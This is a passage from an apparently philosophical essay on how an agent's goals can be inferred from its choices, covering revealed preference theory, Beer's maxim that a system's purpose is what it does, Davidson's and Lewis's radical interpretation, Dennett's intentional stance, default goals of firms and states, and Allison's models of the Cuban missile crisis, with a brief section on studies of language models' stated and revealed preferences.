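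Other violations come from systematic ways of choosing. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first rules out any hotel if another has more stars and costs less, and then picks her favourite of those remaining. Suppose B has more stars than C and costs less, and that in pairwise comparisons she would pick A over B, B over C and C over A. She rules out C and picks A when offered all three, but picks C when offered only A and C. No single ranking fits both choices, but an observer who suspects this procedure can work out from her choices which hotels she rules out and which she favours. We may therefore still learn a good deal about what someone wants from inconsistent choices, if we have some idea of how she chooses.

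Sen also objected that even consistent choosers do not always pursue their own goals. Osmani reports his distinction between sympathy, in which another person's welfare affects one's own, and commitment, in which one does something because one feels one ought to. A man might visit his aunt every Sunday because he once promised to, and get nothing out of it. His visits reveal a preference for visiting only if "preference" covers everything that moves a person to choose, including promises. Some theorists define it that broadly, but then we cannot tell from his preference whether he visits for company, for an inheritance or only to keep his word.

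### The argument from belief

People's choices depend on what they believe, so nobody can infer their preferences from their choices without knowing the beliefs behind them. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado, his choice doesn't show that he prefers wasabi to an empty spoon. Similarly, if the bookseller thinks that the would-be tenant is a swindler, her refusal doesn't show how she ranks the shop against 2,400 a month from an honest tenant.

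Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of this. She argues that economists must describe a person's options in a way that fits the person's beliefs. They would say, for example, that Sam chose a spoonful of what he took to be avocado. She calls this a "limited mentalism" and thinks economists can still treat a preference as what someone chooses or would choose, without saying anything about motives.

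A later article in the journal *Ergo* questions whether the description really leaves out motives. Sam has many beliefs about the spoonful, including that it is green and that it is on a metal spoon, and somebody has to decide which of them to include. Thoma's rule is to include a feature if believing it present or absent would change Sam's choice. But those are just the features his preferences depend on, so according to the article her rule implicitly relies on preferences.

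Thoma could answer that we can discover by experiment that the label on the bowl affects what Sam eats, without having any theory of why. That would meet the objection about motives. But we would still need to know what Sam believed when he picked up the spoon, and we can work that out from his behaviour only if we already have some idea of what he wants. The argument from belief therefore succeeds when the purpose is to identify goals.

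### Whether a choice can explain itself

We often explain what people do by their preferences. But if the bookseller's preference for keeping the shop is only a pattern in her choices, then saying that she keeps it because she prefers to is circular. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, quotes a reply from I. M. D. Little, an early defender of revealed preference, who wrote that a map of England does explain the terrain of England, although the mapmaker works only from the terrain. Thoma calls this a thin kind of explanation, because it shows how one choice fits in with others. It would help someone predict what the bookseller will do when the next tenant rings, but it would not tell them what causes her choices.

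Thoma gives a more ambitious defence, using her own breakfasts as an example. One morning she drinks coffee because she prefers the taste. The next, she drinks tea because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. These are good explanations, and they cite broad desires, for a taste and for calm. A formal model of her choices cannot simply rank coffee against tea, because she would then seem to contradict herself. It has to rank much more specific outcomes, such as coffee on a morning without a meeting when there is enough left for her flatmate.

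She doubts that people usually have attitudes to anything so specific. On an ordinary morning she just likes coffee and drinks it. If we treat the preferences in the model as mental states, we credit her with attitudes that she probably never formed and that explain less than her liking for coffee does. She concludes that it is better to treat the preferences as descriptions of her choices, and to use the pattern of those choices as evidence of her broader desires. This also lets economists apply the same models to people who choose out of habit, and to rats and pigeons.

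According to the reply in *Ergo*, a preference may be whatever state inside a person selects between options, even if she never consciously formed it. On this view, it matters whether we are describing her choices or what produces them. Suppose we watch the coffee drinker only on mornings when she has no meeting. "She always prefers coffee" then correctly describes everything we have seen, but it is false as an account of what produces her choices, as we will find out the next time she has a meeting. Her choice can also change without any change in her taste. If someone jogs her arm and she picks up the tea by mistake, that gives her no reason to choose tea tomorrow, whereas a lasting change in her taste for coffee would affect her choices on both days.

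Both sides treat people's choices as evidence, and they disagree mainly about what economists should mean by "preference". Thoma may well be right about that meaning. But we would ordinarily count the taste for coffee and the wish to stay calm as the person's aims, and on Thoma's own account we have to infer them from the pattern of that person's choices. Even this defence of the behavioural reading does not support the view that a person's goals simply are what her behaviour reveals.

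### The purpose of a system

Stafford Beer's maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID) applies a similar idea to organisations. It comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, animals and institutions, whose practitioners often treated a system as a closed box and studied only its inputs and outputs. The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in 2025. His follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, answered readers who had defended it. One pointed out that Beer was a consultant and would have spent his days with clients who defended a failing arrangement by repeating what it was supposed to do. Another quoted Beer's corollary that it is pointless to claim that a system's purpose is "to do what it constantly fails to do".

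A third reader quoted a less blunt version from the systems analyst Donella Meadows. She advised watching how a system behaves for a while, and wrote that "purposes are deduced from behavior, not from rhetoric or stated goals". Her version lets an observer consider how a system responds to disturbance, which is much more informative than a list of its effects. Alexander agrees that this way of talking makes sense for systems that nobody designed.

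Alexander's main complaint about Beer's maxim is that it doesn't distinguish a system's side effects from its purpose. New York's buses emit a great deal of carbon dioxide, but their purpose is to carry passengers. He imagines a city department whose job is to emit as much carbon dioxide as possible, and whose pipes motorcyclists happen to use as roads. Both organisations move people and pollute, but they plainly have different purposes. One reader suggested asking whether the people in charge would get rid of the bad effect if they could keep the good one. The people who run the buses presumably would. Alexander likes this test, though he notes that the answer can depend on who is asked. A charity's board might be willing to stop paying the chief executive if the poor would do just as well, but the chief executive might not agree.

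Alexander objects to the corollary because organisations often fail at what they are trying to do. Iran's intelligence agency has repeatedly failed to keep Israel from infiltrating and attacking the country's nuclear programme. Yet if we assume that it is trying to prevent this, we can expect it to question security staff and intercept Israeli communications, whereas without that assumption we would have no idea what to expect. Alexander applies the same reasoning to a cancer hospital that cures two thirds of its patients. If the cure rate rose, the managers would dismiss anyone who proposed bringing it back down, and they would probably adopt a cheap and easy way of curing more people, so curing exactly two thirds is not the hospital's purpose.

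These are strong arguments, and they appeal to behaviour. The evidence that the agency wants to stop infiltration is that it questions staff, and the evidence about the hospital is how its managers would respond to a proposal. Alexander's examples count against inferring an organisation's purpose from its results, but not against inferring it from what its members do to bring about results.

### Failure that nobody corrects

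The most popular defence of the maxim among Alexander's readers was the more modest claim that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, that purpose may matter less than another purpose that it achieves. Alexander agrees that this possibility should be considered, but objects that the maxim turns it into a certainty, and so encourages people to suspect a plot when a problem may just be hard.

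Reddy's *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes* tries to say when it is reasonable to infer a system's purpose from what it does. Ukraine's army is in a stalemate with Russia because Russia is a powerful enemy, so the stalemate tells us little about what the army is for. If its commanders could greatly improve their chances by reorganising it and didn't, we might wonder whether it existed to give status to an elite. The inference is more reasonable for a civil service that rewards caution and slowness. Its leaders may speak of rapid innovation, but they could change what they reward, and until they do, the service will stay cautious.

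Alexander would rather say that the goal of such a civil service is rapid change and that bad incentives prevent it. Reddy answers that goals belong to individuals, whereas systems have purposes, in the sense that a thermostat's purpose is to keep a room at a steady temperature and a bird's wings are for flying, even though nobody had to intend the wings. This is a good use of the word, but it makes the maxim less relevant here. A test of instrumental rationality has to assess whether something is pursuing its aim sensibly, and we cannot ask that of a wing because it is not trying to do anything.

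Reddy also asks whose intentions would count if we identified an institution's purpose with somebody's goals, since its founders, leaders and staff may want different things. But the maxim raises a similar problem, because we have to decide what counts as the system. One reader suggested that the organisations paid to end homelessness in San Francisco really exist to collect the money, since the problem has only got worse. Alexander replies that some groups build shelters while others fight to stop the police from forcing people into them. Each does roughly what it says it does, but their efforts cancel out, so an observer who treats them as one system will find a purpose that none of them has.

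It seems best to keep the defence and drop the maxim. Persistent failure is evidence of another aim if the people in charge know they are failing, have a workable remedy, and still do not use it. By that standard, an intelligence agency that changes its methods after every breach gives us no reason to doubt its purpose, however often it fails. But the bookshop owner has seen five years of losses in her accounts, and the longer she refuses the tenant who keeps ringing, the harder it is to believe that she is after a profit.

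Even then the evidence is not proof, because people can also know of a remedy and be unable to bring themselves to use it. Alexander discusses students who always write their term papers the night before and get terrible grades. Alexander thinks it is usually more accurate to say that such students give too much weight to the present moment than to say, as some self-help writers would, that they secretly want to fail, perhaps to defy a strict father. Likewise, the bookseller who cannot face the empty shelves may still want to make a living.

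## Goals as the best interpretation of all the evidence

The student who writes every term paper the night before and the bookseller who cannot face the empty shelves both act in ways that count against the goals they claim to have, without ruling those goals out. Other evidence might settle what their goals are, such as what they expect to happen, what they have planned, and how they react when things go badly. Interpretationists hold that an agent's goals are the ones that figure in the best overall account of all this evidence. On their view, an interpreter has to assign beliefs and goals together, and no single statement or choice is decisive.

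Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, defines desire and belief in terms of each other. A person who desires something is inclined to do what would help to achieve it if her beliefs were true. A person who believes something is inclined to do what would help to satisfy her desires if the belief were true. An observer therefore has to identify a person's desires and beliefs together.

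Davidson called a matching belief and desire the agent's "primary reason" for an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of a man who flips a switch because he wants light and believes that the switch will turn it on. In doing so, he also alerts a prowler in the bushes, whom he knows nothing about. Flipping the switch, lighting the room and alerting the prowler are the same event, but only the first two descriptions fit his reason. So an interpreter who finds the right belief and desire also learns which of the many things the person did were the ones he was trying to do.

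### One refusal, many explanations

Suppose that a school may open next to the bookshop. If it does, the shop will make 3,600 a month, and if it doesn't, the shop will go on losing 400. The tenant still offers 2,000 a month. Let p be the probability that the bookseller gives to the school's opening, and let v be what a month in her own shop is worth to her in money, apart from what the shop earns. Refusing the tenant makes sense by her own lights if

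3,600p − 400(1 − p) + v ≥ 2,000,

which simplifies to 4,000p + v ≥ 2,400. Very different women could satisfy this.

| Probability she gives to the school (p) | Least value of v that makes sense of the refusal | What she would be like |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | Interested only in money, and hopeful |
| 0.3 | 1,200 | Fond of the shop, and fairly hopeful |
| 0 | 2,400 | Devoted to the shop, with no hope of the school |

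Watching her turn down more tenants won't tell us which of these women she is. If she accepts an offer of 3,000, we learn that 4,000p + v is at most 3,400, but we still know only about the sum. We need a choice that depends on p and not on v. Suppose a customer offers to sell her a ticket for 10 that pays 100 if the school opens, and she declines. If she is thinking only of the money, p is at most 0.1, so v is at least 2,000 and she is keeping the shop mainly for its own sake.

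Frank Ramsey worked out a general method of this kind in the 1920s. The interpreter first looks for an event that the person does not care about in itself and thinks as likely as not. Suppose she prefers a holiday to a new coat, but does not mind whether she gets the holiday if the event happens and the coat if it doesn't, or the other way round. Then she must think the event has an even chance. Her choices between gambles on that event show how much more she wants one thing than another. The interpreter can then use those values to measure how likely she thinks anything else is.

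Davidson built on Ramsey's method and on a later version by Richard Jeffrey. Marcia Cavell explains in her introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004) that he added a theory of meaning to their method. The addition is necessary because we can learn nothing from the bookseller's answer to the customer unless we know what she took his offer to mean. She may also think gambling is wrong, in which case we can infer little about the school from her refusal. To rule that out, we need more evidence about her, which we will also have to interpret.

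### Charity

Davidson's solution is clearest when the interpreter does not know the speaker's language at all. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe the apparent circle in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. The interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes to find out what her sentences mean, but he also needs to know what they mean to find out what she believes. Davidson thought the interpreter could escape this circle by assuming that most of her beliefs are true and consistent, as far as he can judge. The interpreter can often tell that she holds a sentence true before he knows what it means, so he can look at the circumstances in which she holds each sentence true and work out what it must mean.

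This assumption is the principle of charity, and people also rely on it when they share a language. A customer who hears the bookseller call her shop "empty" while she stands among four thousand books concludes that she means there are no other customers, not that she can't see the books.

Davidson argues that without charity there would be nothing to interpret, because a person can be mistaken about something only against a background of true beliefs. If we credited a man with the belief that the school will open in May, and also with the beliefs that schools have no pupils, are made of water and cannot open, we would lose our grounds for saying that his first belief was about a school.

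Davidson applied the principle to desires and values as well. The review of *Problems of Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his claim that "common ground is not subsequent to understanding, but a condition of it". His claim is harder to accept for goals than for ordinary beliefs, because people disagree much more about what is worth having than about whether it is raining. An interpreter who would readily take 2,000 a month will be inclined to see the bookseller's refusal as a mistake.

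### Lewis's constraints

David Lewis offered a fuller list of the rules an interpretation has to satisfy, in a paper that began, as Stalnaker notes in *Lewis on Intentionality*, as a response to Davidson. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his whole history, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. He asks how the physical facts could determine the rest. He isn't proposing a practical method, since nobody could ever have so much information. His rules are meant to be common sense about people, put in order:

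- **Charity:** Karl believes and desires what he ought to, allowing for his evidence and upbringing.
- **Rationalization:** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, he does whatever has the highest expected utility for him.
- **Truthfulness:** Karl and the people he talks to try to say things only when they are true, and expect this of each other.
- **Generativity:** The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.
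- **Manifestation:** His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- **Triangle:** His beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Charity and rationalization are the main principles for identifying goals. Rationalization alone is far too easy to satisfy. If a man puts salt in his coffee, takes a sip and pulls a face, we could make this perfectly rational by supposing that he believes salty coffee improves the memory, or that he wanted an excuse to pull a face. Charity counts against both explanations unless something in his life has led him to such a belief or desire. It is more charitable overall to suppose that he mistook the salt for sugar, even though this gives him a false belief.

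Lewis also answers the worry about unusual goals. His improved version of charity requires that some set of basic values would produce roughly our desires in someone with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires in someone with his. A cruder version would give Karl our own desires. An interpreter who would let the premises should therefore ask what he would want if he believed what the bookseller believes. Even this may be too strict, because upbringing can change a person's basic values, and Lewis admits that common sense does not tell us exactly how. In his example, Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel. Lewis concludes that we should not apply the principle too stringently. That seems right, but it leaves the interpreter with less guidance when a person's goals are most unusual.

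Sometimes no interpretation satisfies all the rules, and several compromises are equally good. Lewis suggests that the confused desires of a compulsive thief might be like this, so that there is no definite answer to what the thief wants. But he refuses to believe that two different interpretations could both satisfy every rule perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the rules. He calls this a credo and gives no argument for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the contrary view that there is never a uniquely correct way to settle what a person means and believes.

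### What a statement is worth

An interpretationist does not give even sincere statements priority over other evidence. Lewis considers a procedure, modelled on Davidson's, in which the interpreter works out the beliefs of a person, Karl, mainly from what he says, and uses the rest of his behaviour only at the end, to find out what he wants. Lewis objects that this gives language too much importance. He would rather begin with everything Karl does, with his speech "merely included along with all the rest". He would settle what Karl believes and wants before asking what Karl's words mean.

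In ordinary life we already know the language, but the same approach is useful. When the bookseller says "I want to make a living", we can ask what would explain her saying it, as we would with any other action. If she is asking a bank manager for a loan, she would probably say it whatever her goal was, so it gives him almost no evidence of her goal. It is much better evidence if she says it to her sister, who has no money to lend and doesn't care what happens to the shop. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that she would say it to her sister if it were true, and a 20 per cent chance if it were false. After hearing it, the sister should multiply the odds that it is true by four.

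Statements are still among the best evidence of a person's goals. People who lied most of the time could not sustain a shared language, which is the point of Lewis's principle of truthfulness. Speech can also convey what no other behaviour could. A shop owner can say that she means to keep her shop until her daughter leaves school and then sell it, which nobody could tell from watching the shop. But Lewis's rule that beliefs show in what people say has no counterpart for desires. He thinks there should be one but says he does not quite see how to state it. Davidson's defence of first-person authority has a similar gap.

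### Dennett and the test of prediction

Daniel Dennett turned interpretation into a way of predicting behaviour. To take his "intentional stance" towards something, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs are true. We could in principle predict a person's movements from physics instead, but hardly anyone could do the calculation. Dennett imagines a woman who answers the telephone, asks her husband whether he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. A neighbour who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics would need to track an astronomical number of particles to make the same prediction.

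For Dennett, to have beliefs and goals is to be reliably predictable in this way. He saw that this view might seem to count too many things as having beliefs and goals. A lectern's behaviour, for example, always fits the claim that it wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. But this claim predicts nothing that we could not predict by treating the lectern as a heavy piece of furniture, so there is no reason to say it has a goal.

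Requiring an interpreter to predict the next choice offers some protection against the mistake of the detective who rewrites his list after every purchase. Suppose the bookshop owner's behaviour so far fits both the goal of making a living and the goal of spending her days among books. A wholesaler then offers to fill the shop with phone cases and greeting cards, which would earn her 1,500 a month. She should at least be tempted if she is trying to make a living, but she should say no if she wants to spend her days among books.

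The test has to involve new circumstances like these, because someone who noticed only that she refuses every tenant could predict the next refusal just as well without knowing why. The stance also works badly for weakness of will, because it predicts what a rational agent would do. When the predictions fail, Dennett advises us to stop treating the thing as rational for the moment and look at how it is built, as we do when a chess computer freezes mid-game.

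### How an interpreter can find irrationality

If interpreters must see people as reasonable, it may seem that they could never find anyone unreasonable, because they would take every apparent failure as evidence that the person was pursuing some other goal. The test of instrumental rationality would then be useless, since everybody would pass it.

The reply is that charity applies to a person's attitudes and actions as a whole. Davidson, in *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (2004), calls irrationality "a failure within the house of reason", and we can notice the failure only in someone who is otherwise rational. Suppose a nurse tells her friends that she is saving 18,000 for a deposit on a flat. Every payday she moves 300 into a savings account, so it will take her five years. She has turned down a holiday and asked for extra shifts, and she keeps a spreadsheet that shows when she will have enough.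 But four times in the last six months she has sat up late and bought clothes on her phone, spending 900 in all. Each time she felt sick about it the next morning and sent back what she could. She has deleted the shop's app twice.

The explanation that leaves least unexplained is that she wants the flat, knows what it requires, and on four evenings acted against a goal she still had. If we suppose instead that she really wants clothes and talks of a flat for show, we can explain the four evenings, but we need separate explanations for the transfers, the extra shifts and the returned parcels. She could sensibly want both and decide that the clothes are worth a three-month delay, but then she would have no reason to delete the app. We also can't explain the purchases by supposing that she thinks they make no difference, since her own spreadsheet shows the date moving back.

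We interpret her as irrational on those evenings because that makes much better sense of the rest of her life. If she had stopped the transfers in March, kept all the clothes and spoken of the flat only when her mother asked, we would say that she had given up the goal, or that it was never more than a wish. No fixed number of lapses makes one interpretation better than the other.

Davidson's explanation of how a person can do what she thinks worse relies on the difference between a cause and a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of someone who grows a beautiful flower because he wants his neighbour to come into his garden. The neighbour sees the flower and longs for a closer look. The gardener's desire causes this longing but is not the neighbour's reason for it. Davidson suggests that something similar can happen within a single mind, if we think of it as divided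 into parts that are each fairly coherent. The nurse's desire for a coat may cause her to put aside her judgment about the flat without giving her a reason to do so.

The idea of a divided mind explains how such lapses are possible without contradiction, but it does not help an observer recognise one. For that we still need evidence like the spreadsheet and the returned parcels. This method also cannot detect one kind of failure. If somebody's words, plans, feelings and actions all systematically worked against what he wanted, an interpreter would credit him with wanting the opposite. Davidson would say that nothing could then make it true that he wanted what we first supposed, though a critic may think he still has that desire, hidden from everyone.

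### Useful patterns or inner states

Whether such a desire could exist depends on what goals are. Dennett regards them as patterns in behaviour. The patterns are real, because anyone who misses them will miss predictions that others can easily make, but the brain need not contain a separate item for each goal. If two interpreters describe the nurse differently but predict her behaviour equally well, Dennett thinks no further fact would show that one of them is right.

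Many philosophers want something more definite, and Davidson himself gave them an argument for it. A person often has several reasons for doing something but acts on only one. The bookseller may love her shop and also dislike the tenant, and either would make sense of her refusal. Davidson held that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to refuse. If so, fitting the evidence well is not enough to make something her goal in refusing.

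In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) defend the reality of inner states against economists who treat preferences as mere summaries of choices. They point out that the evidence for a theory can be much narrower than what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up broken pots to find out how people lived. In the same way, an economist might study only choices and still learn about minds.

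Their main argument has three premises. The best theories of decision-making describe agents in terms of preferences and beliefs. In any normal science, we should provisionally accept that the things our best theories require exist, as physicists did with electrons. Economics is a normal science. So we should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs exist, unless we have an independent reason to doubt the theories.

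Dietrich and List think this matters in practice. They adapt Sen's story of the polite guest, who takes the medium-sized apple when there are three sizes and the small one when the largest is gone. It would be uncharitable to call him irrational, but he might be following a rule of manners, hoping to impress his hosts, or acting on a complicated preference about apples and occasions. His choices at the table fit all three explanations. An economist who thinks preferences only summarise choices has no reason to ask which explanation is correct, but someone who thinks preferences are real will ask the guest, or watch what he chooses when his hosts have left the room.

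The argument gives good grounds for thinking that something inside people produces the pattern in their choices, but weaker grounds for thinking that each preference in an economist's model corresponds to a state of mind. Thoma's coffee drinker is a counterexample, since she probably never formed some of the very specific preferences in the best model of her choices. Dietrich and List accept that models simplify and idealise, which puts them fairly close to Dennett, who also thinks the patterns are real. The disagreement matters most when two interpretations are equally good. If goals are inner states, one interpretation may be wrong, so it is worth looking for more evidence.

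### Language models

It is hard to tell whether language models have desires, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. They note that some models now plan long programming tasks and try again when a plan fails, which looks like the pursuit of a goal. But users set these goals, and small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly alter a model's behaviour.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models tended to pick the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative, and the more capable models were less likely to have circular preferences. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the values that 24 models stated with their choices in moral dilemmas. When one model could give neutral answers about its values,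 the correlation between its stated values and its choices rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. An interpreter should therefore be wary of a ranking that depends on forcing a model to choose.

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers must observe how a model behaves in many settings before they can call one of its internal states a belief or a desire, even though they can examine its internal workings in detail.

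### Karl and others like him

Lewis came to think he had been wrong to consider Karl on his own. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) compares Karl to a mass-produced pocket calculator. In calculators of this model, a certain hardware state counts as storing a particular number in register 17 because of what that state normally does. Suppose the state does something else in one defective calculator. If we had only that calculator, we would have no reason to say it was storing the number. Because we know how the others work, we rightly say that it has the number in register 17 and is failing to use it properly.

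Lewis thinks that people can be like this too. Karl may want fame even if the best interpretation of him alone would not say so, provided that he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in most people. His failure could then be so thorough that no one could find it by studying him alone. What Karl wants would also depend partly on how other people work, which Lewis admits is uncomfortable, since a desire seems to be a fact about the person who has it. To limit this problem, he insists that such cases must be rare, because a state that usually did something else would not be the desire for fame.

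Lewis also concedes that it may be unclear which kind Karl belongs to, and that Karl's desires could depend on the answer. He uses "kind" to mean a group of creatures or machines that work alike inside. Human beings might be such a kind, but shopkeepers are not, so his argument gives no reason to think that a bookseller wants a profit just because most shopkeepers do.

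## Goals inferred from the kind of entity

People presume that a shopkeeper wants a profit, even though shopkeepers may not all work alike inside, as Lewis's calculators do. They also presume that politicians want re-election and that states want security. In 1971 the economist William Niskanen proposed that the heads of government bureaus try to maximise their budgets. Default goals like these are convenient because an observer can use them before knowing anything about the particular case. For example, someone who hears only that a supermarket has raised the price of milk can guess that it did so to increase its profit.

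Observers justify assigning default goals to a kind of entity by appealing to selection, legal and social roles, or biological function. These often explain why something exists or survives without showing that it is trying to achieve anything.

### Firms that survive

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists could do without the assumption that firms try to maximise profit. He thought that telling a manager to maximise profit gives her no guidance when the future is uncertain, because each of her plans has a range of possible results. One plan may have a higher average profit but also a greater risk of a large loss. She can choose the range she prefers, but her preference depends on her attitude to risk as well as on profit.

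Alchian proposed to explain firms by selection rather than by their owners' aims. Only firms that make a profit stay in business, whatever those aims are. They don't have to make the largest possible profit, only to do better than their actual competitors. He imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where the traffic will be, although none of the travellers chose a road for its petrol.

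Even long survival is weak evidence of a firm's skill or purpose. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. So we need to know how many firms started at the same time as a century-old firm before we infer anything from its survival.

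Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms whose conduct is far from profit-maximising tend to fail, so economists may treat the rest as if they were maximising. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which grow roughly where they would if each leaf were seeking sunlight. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists admire Alchian's paper as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists admire it as a defence of maximisation. Manne and Zywicki combine the two readings in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (2014). They take Alchian to hold that firms cannot maximise profit, but that economists can model them as if they did because markets favour the firms that best fit their circumstances.

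Selection can make something behave as if it had a goal that it does not have. A leaf does not want light, and profit can explain why a shop has survived even if its owner runs it only to spite a rival. Survival is still indirect evidence of an owner's goals if trying to make a profit helps a firm to make one. Suppose that the owners of half of all new shops seek profit, and that 60 per cent of their shops last five years, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Then two thirds of the shops that last five years have owners who seek profit. The more survival depends on luck, the closer the two survival rates will be, and the less we can learn about an owner's goals from the age of her shop.

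### Roles, rewards and functions

A passenger boarding a plane presumes from the pilot's role that he intends to land it safely, although she has never met him. He has accepted a job whose duties include landing safely, and his employer and the law will hold him to them. Roles support default goals more directly than selection does, because a person can learn what a role requires and make it his aim. But he can also know what it requires without making it his aim. A night guard, for example, may know that his job is to protect the warehouse and aim only to get through his shift.

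The law also gives more reason to presume a profit motive in some businesses than in others. In Britain, directors have a duty to promote the success of their company for the benefit of its members, who in most companies are its shareholders. A woman who runs a shop with her own money has no duty to anyone to make a profit. It is therefore safer to presume that the manager of a bookshop chain seeks a profit than that the owner of a single bookshop does.

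Niskanen based his presumption that bureau heads seek larger budgets on incentives, since an official's salary, reputation and power tend to rise with her budget. No statute requires the head of a bureau to seek more money, and governments do not regularly close bureaus that fail to grow. The incentives give us some reason to expect officials to want larger budgets, but only if they notice these rewards and care about them. The official duties of the post suggest a different default goal, which is to serve the public.

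The presumption that politicians want re-election is better supported. Those who lose elections leave office, and even a politician who cares only about clean rivers needs votes to do much about them. Re-election may therefore be one of her goals, but only as a means to clean rivers.

In the 1980s the philosopher Ruth Millikan developed an influential account of biological function, on which a thing's function is roughly what its ancestors did that explains why things of that kind kept being reproduced. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, so only pumping is their function. The account can therefore separate functions from side effects, which Beer's maxim about the purpose of a system cannot do. It also allows a thing to have a function that it fails to perform. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, even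 though hardly any of them do.

However, a function is an effect that explains survival, and a heart is not trying to pump. The functions of a person's organs are not her goals either. A couple who use contraception have organs for reproduction, but they are not trying to reproduce and failing. Millikan does connect functions with goals when she discusses desires. She thinks the function of a desire is to help bring about what is desired. This may help to explain how a state of someone's brain can be a desire for fame, but it does not show whether she has that desire.

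### The missiles in Cuba

Scholars have often relied on default goals to explain what states do. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1969) examined how scholars explained events such as the Soviet Union's installation of nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962. He found that most of them treated a government as a single decision-maker with consistent goals, an approach he called the rational policy model, or Model I. Its users infer that if a state did something, it must have had an end for which that action was the best available means. They presume from the start that the end concerns national security or national interests, and use the details of the action to identify it more specifically.

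Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American military, gave the most widely cited explanation of the missiles. They concluded, by eliminating other aims, that Soviet leaders mainly wanted to overcome the large American lead in nuclear weapons. They argued that far fewer medium-range missiles would have been enough to defend Cuba, which American-backed Cuban exiles had invaded the year before. The Soviet Union was also installing intermediate-range missiles, which cost more and were easier to see. These more expensive missiles did not fit the aim of testing American intentions either, so Horelick and Rush rejected that explanation too.

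The aim they settled on fits the size of the deployment well. In the Model I account that Allison sets out, the missiles would have doubled Soviet missile capability and outflanked the American early-warning system. But another aim fits it too. Course notes on Allison from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest that the Soviet Union wanted to press the United States to leave Berlin, and threatened American territory to discourage the use of force there. More missiles within reach of American cities would have helped with either aim, and Soviet leaders could easily have had both.

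The argument that the Soviet Union did not send missiles to Cuba to defend the island also assumes that it sent no more than its aim required. A nervous government might send too many missiles, and a military organisation might send whatever its usual plans called for. The size of the deployment makes defending Cuba a less likely aim, but rules it out only if we already know that the state chose the best means to its end. Horelick and Rush assumed that the Soviet Union was instrumentally rational in order to find its goal, so we can't then use the same deployment to test whether it was.

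Allison proposed two alternatives to Model I. In the organisational process model, or Model II, government actions are the output of large organisations following established routines. In the bureaucratic politics model, or Model III, they result from bargaining among officials who want different things. An earlier version of the article, also called *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), explains how each model changes the question.

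| Model | Question about the missiles | What would explain them |
|---|---|---|
| I: rational policy | Why did the Soviet Union decide to place missiles in Cuba? | A national goal that made this a reasonable choice |
| II: organisational process | Which organisations produced which parts of the deployment? | Procedures that those organisations already had |
| III: bureaucratic politics | Whose bargaining with whom led to the critical decisions? | The power, positions and manoeuvres of the main players |

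Allison illustrates the difference with a chess game that we see only on a screen. At first we would assume that one player was moving the black pieces to win. After several games we might suspect that separate organisations controlled different pieces, each repeating its own routine. Or we might notice that a rook's move led to the loss of a black knight and gained the side nothing, but made that rook the chief guardian of the palace. That would suggest that several players on the same side were competing for position.

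Soviet crews in Cuba did not camouflage the missile sites before American aircraft photographed them. This is hard to explain if a single planner was trying to install the missiles in secret. In *Essence of Decision*, the book that grew out of the article, Allison explained that the crews built the sites much as they built them at home, where they had no need to hide them. If so, nobody chose to leave the missiles visible, and we should not look for a goal that their visibility served. We can still criticise the Soviet leaders for failing to make sure that their orders suited their aim. If Model III is right, an action may be a compromise that suits nobody's aim very well, even though each official who bargained over it acted sensibly.

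Model I also creates puzzles. In 1967 American commentators wondered why the Soviet Union was paying for an expensive missile defence while it seemed to be seeking better relations with the United States. Allison points out that this is a paradox only if one consistent actor chose both policies. Users of the model can also explain away its failed predictions. When American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would build far more missiles than the United States, and it did not, some of them concluded that it had mistakenly missed the opportunity, when they could have asked whether they had misjudged its goal.

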